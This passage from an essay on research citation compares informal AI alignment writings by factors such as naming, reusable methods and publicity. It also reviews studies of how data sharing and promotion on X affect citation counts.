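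| Work | Cited in machine learning? | arXiv version | Known institution | Concrete result or example | Reusable object | Coined name | Main citation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming list and essay | Yes | No | Yes, DeepMind | Yes | Definition, set of cases | Yes | Definition, examples |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Yes | Yes | Partly, MIRI | No | Definitions | Yes | Definition |
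| The logit lens post | Yes | No | No | Yes | Procedure | Yes | Method |
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Yes | No | Yes, Anthropic | Yes | Terms, way of analysing weights | Yes | Definition |
| *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | Yes | No | Small non-profit | No, a thought experiment | Statement of a problem | Yes | Definition |
| The Goodhart's law paper | Yes, 57 by 2022 | Yes | No | No, illustrations only | Four categories | Yes | Probably definition |
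| Activation addition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Procedure | Yes | Method |
| The grokking analysis | Yes, as the later paper | Yes, extended | Not for the post | Yes | Notebook, measurements | No | Result or method |
| "Simulators" | At least sometimes | No | No | No | Two terms and a frame | Yes | Background |
| *Reward is not the optimization target* | At least by its author | No | No | No | A distinction | Partly | Unclear |
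| "AGI Ruin" | Unclear | No | Yes, MIRI | No | Hardly any | No | Probably background |
| Kao and colleagues' BERT paper | Rarely for the lens | Yes | Yes, a university | Yes | Procedure | No | Little evidence |
| Rice and Manheim's paper | Not by 2022 | Yes | No | No | A classification | No | None by 2022 |

### Reading the table by factor

Four of the eight clear successes were posted on arXiv, and so were both of the papers that had little success. Only two of the eight were published under a large laboratory's name. Neither factor distinguishes the clear successes from the works that had little success, though both probably helped particular works.

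Concreteness does slightly better. Five of the eight successes report an experiment or real cases. The mesa-optimization paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and the Goodhart paper do not, so an abstract piece can succeed. Kao's team had a concrete result, but papers rarely cite their work for its method. Concreteness may matter more for the kind of citation a work gets. Papers cite the abstract works mainly for definitions, while all the works cited for methods or examples are concrete, as one would expect.

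Curated lists have a poor record. Krakovna's is the only list of cases among the successes. The Goodhart paper, also a success, is a classification, but Rice and Manheim's paper is a classification too and "AGI Ruin" is a list, and neither succeeded. Readers valued Krakovna's list for its documented examples and the term that came with them.

A reusable object is the only factor that all eight successes share. This is partly hindsight, because an author who cites a work has usually taken something from it, and it is easy to call that thing reusable afterward. The factor needs a test that someone can apply on the day a post appears, and a fair one is whether a researcher who rejects the rest of the work could still use part of it.

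The central idea of the mesa-optimization paper is easy to use without its argument about risk, and von Oswald's group did so. The logit lens calculation also works whatever one thinks of the post's interpretation. "AGI Ruin" is hardly useful to readers who reject its conclusion, because most of its value is in persuading them of it. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer can be used without accepting his claim, but the claim is the title of the post, and people who mention the post are probably discussing the claim.

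Kao's paper passes as well. A reusable part is therefore not enough, since theirs was nearly the same as nostalgebraist's.

The difference between those two is the best evidence that naming matters. Seven of the eight successes introduced or popularised a term, and the exception studied a phenomenon that other researchers had already named. An author who uses a technique's name has to say where the name comes from. Without the name "the logit lens", an author could describe applying a model's output layer to its hidden states in a sentence and cite nobody. The comparison between the two doesn't isolate the effect of naming, because nostalgebraist also used a more relevant model and supplied a notebook.

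Naming an idea isn't enough either. In the 2022 forum ranking, the post that introduced the "sharp left turn" had 97 links, more than Turner's post. The term refers to the idea that an AI's abilities may suddenly spread to new areas while its alignment does not. The main post on "shard theory", an account of how values form during learning, had 43 links. Both terms seem to have stayed mostly within alignment writing, and readers need to accept a good deal of theory before using them.

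At most, these cases suggest that machine learning papers cite a work more when it has a separable part and a name for that part. The evidence is weak because five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and there are only 13 cases, eight of which are in the table because they succeeded. The factors also overlap. For example, the specification gaming essay has a laboratory's name, real examples, a definition and a term. The list and the mesa-optimization paper also had three or four more years to collect citations than anything from 2022.

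### Do papers that share data get more citations?

Studies of ordinary journal articles can test part of the idea on a much larger scale. If other researchers cite what they can reuse, articles that share their data should get more citations than those that don't.

Colavizza, Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *The citation advantage of linking publications to research data*, collected 531,889 articles published by PLOS and BMC. Many contain a short statement about where to find the data. They labelled 380 of these statements by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest by whether the data were unavailable, available on request, included with the article, or in a public repository. They then ran a regression on 367,836 articles to predict citations in the first three years, controlling for the date, the field, the number of authors and references, and the authors' earlier citation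 records.

Articles that linked to a repository had up to 25% more citations. When the researchers also controlled for the individual journal, a repository link was the only type of statement that still made a significant difference, while a promise to share data on request did not. This fits the reuse explanation, since a repository is the easiest form of sharing for readers to use.

The average article had 1.13 citations, so a 25% gain is only about 0.29 of a citation. The count is limited to citations from a free collection of biomedical articles, which captures about 18% of the citations in Web of Science, a commercial database. Scaled up to Web of Science's coverage, the gain would be around 1.6 citations per article.

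Reuse is also only one of the explanations Colavizza's team gives. Authors may take more care with the data for their better articles, successful groups have more resources for sharing, and open data makes a result more believable. The team's figures point to selection. When some BMC journals encouraged a data statement but did not require it, only 6% of articles had one, and 66% of those linked to a repository. In 2017 and 2018, when the statement was required, 12% of BMC articles linked to one. People who share data without being told to are unusual, and they probably differ from other authors in other ways too.

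A newer study, *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2024), found a much smaller effect. It applied a similar method to about 122,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and looked at several practices together. Sharing data in a repository was associated with 4.3% more citations, and sharing code with no significant gain. Posting an earlier preprint was associated with 20.2% more, not counting citations of the preprint itself.

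The two studies cover different years and use different models, so the drop from 25% to 4.3% has no single obvious cause. Data sharing has become more common, which would make it a weaker sign of an unusual author. The 2024 model also separates the effect of sharing data from that of posting preprints, and an author who does one may well do the other. The newer estimate gives little support to the view that anything reusable attracts citations.

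The result for code seems worse for the hypothesis, given how much the notebooks may have helped the logit lens and the grokking analysis. But about 85% of the articles come from PLOS, most are in biology and medicine, and only 7,704 are in computing. Biologists usually share code so that others can check their analysis. Nostalgebraist's notebook let people apply a method to their own text, which is closer to publishing a tool. No study of this size seems to distinguish code shared for checking from code shared as a tool.

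### Do promoted papers?

A work may also succeed because many people hear about it, regardless of its content. The table omits this factor because nobody recorded how widely each piece circulated when it was new.

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured the effect of sharing AI papers on X, formerly Twitter. They studied two people with large followings, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly post links to new arXiv papers. The researchers tried to match each paper the two had shared with an unshared paper from the same conference or journal and the same year, with a similar topic and authors of similar standing. They found matches for 6,890 papers shared by AK and 955 shared by Komatsuzaki.

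The median paper that AK shared had 24 citations, compared with 14 for its matched group. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. Half of the posts appeared within a day of the paper's release and 95% within a week, so the accounts were not simply picking papers that already had many citations.

They could still have been picking better papers. Among the 939 pairs for which the researchers found reviewers' scores, the shared papers did not score significantly higher. The researchers then used those scores to correct for any quality that the matching had missed. In their formula, Y is whether a paper is highly cited and N is whether it is highly rated:

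effect = average of (Y − N) for shared papers − average of (Y − N) for unshared papers

Suppose 60% of the shared papers and 41% of the others are in the top half for citations, a gap of 19 points. If 53% of the shared papers and 50% of the others are in the top half for review scores, the method attributes 3 points of that gap to quality and the other 16 to sharing. The actual gaps in citations before this correction were 19 points for the top half, 16 for the top quarter and 9 for the top tenth. The corrected estimates were smaller, but all were significantly above zero.

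The correction works only if hidden qualities affect citations and review scores equally. People who choose papers for a large audience may have a good sense of what will become popular, a quality reviewers don't necessarily reward. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and Weissburg's team cites two outside AI, from 2016 and 2023, that found no significant effect of tweets on citations. The team replies that AI researchers use X much more than people in other fields do, and that the two accounts it studied have many more followers than those in earlier studies. That is plausible, but the trials have the stronger design, and the true effect is probably smaller than the difference in medians.

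Publicity could explain part of the apparent effect of concrete examples. The story of a boat that catches fire while circling for points fits in a tweet, and Krakovna saw people post their favourite rows from her list. A definition of pseudo-alignment is much harder to share that way. If funny examples help mainly by bringing a work to more people, a dull but equally well-documented list would have got fewer citations.

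The two accounts can't have done this for most of the informal works in the table. Weissburg and colleagues chose the accounts partly because they share new arXiv papers, and built the dataset from links to arXiv and to paper pages on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The dataset would therefore not include a link to the logit lens post.
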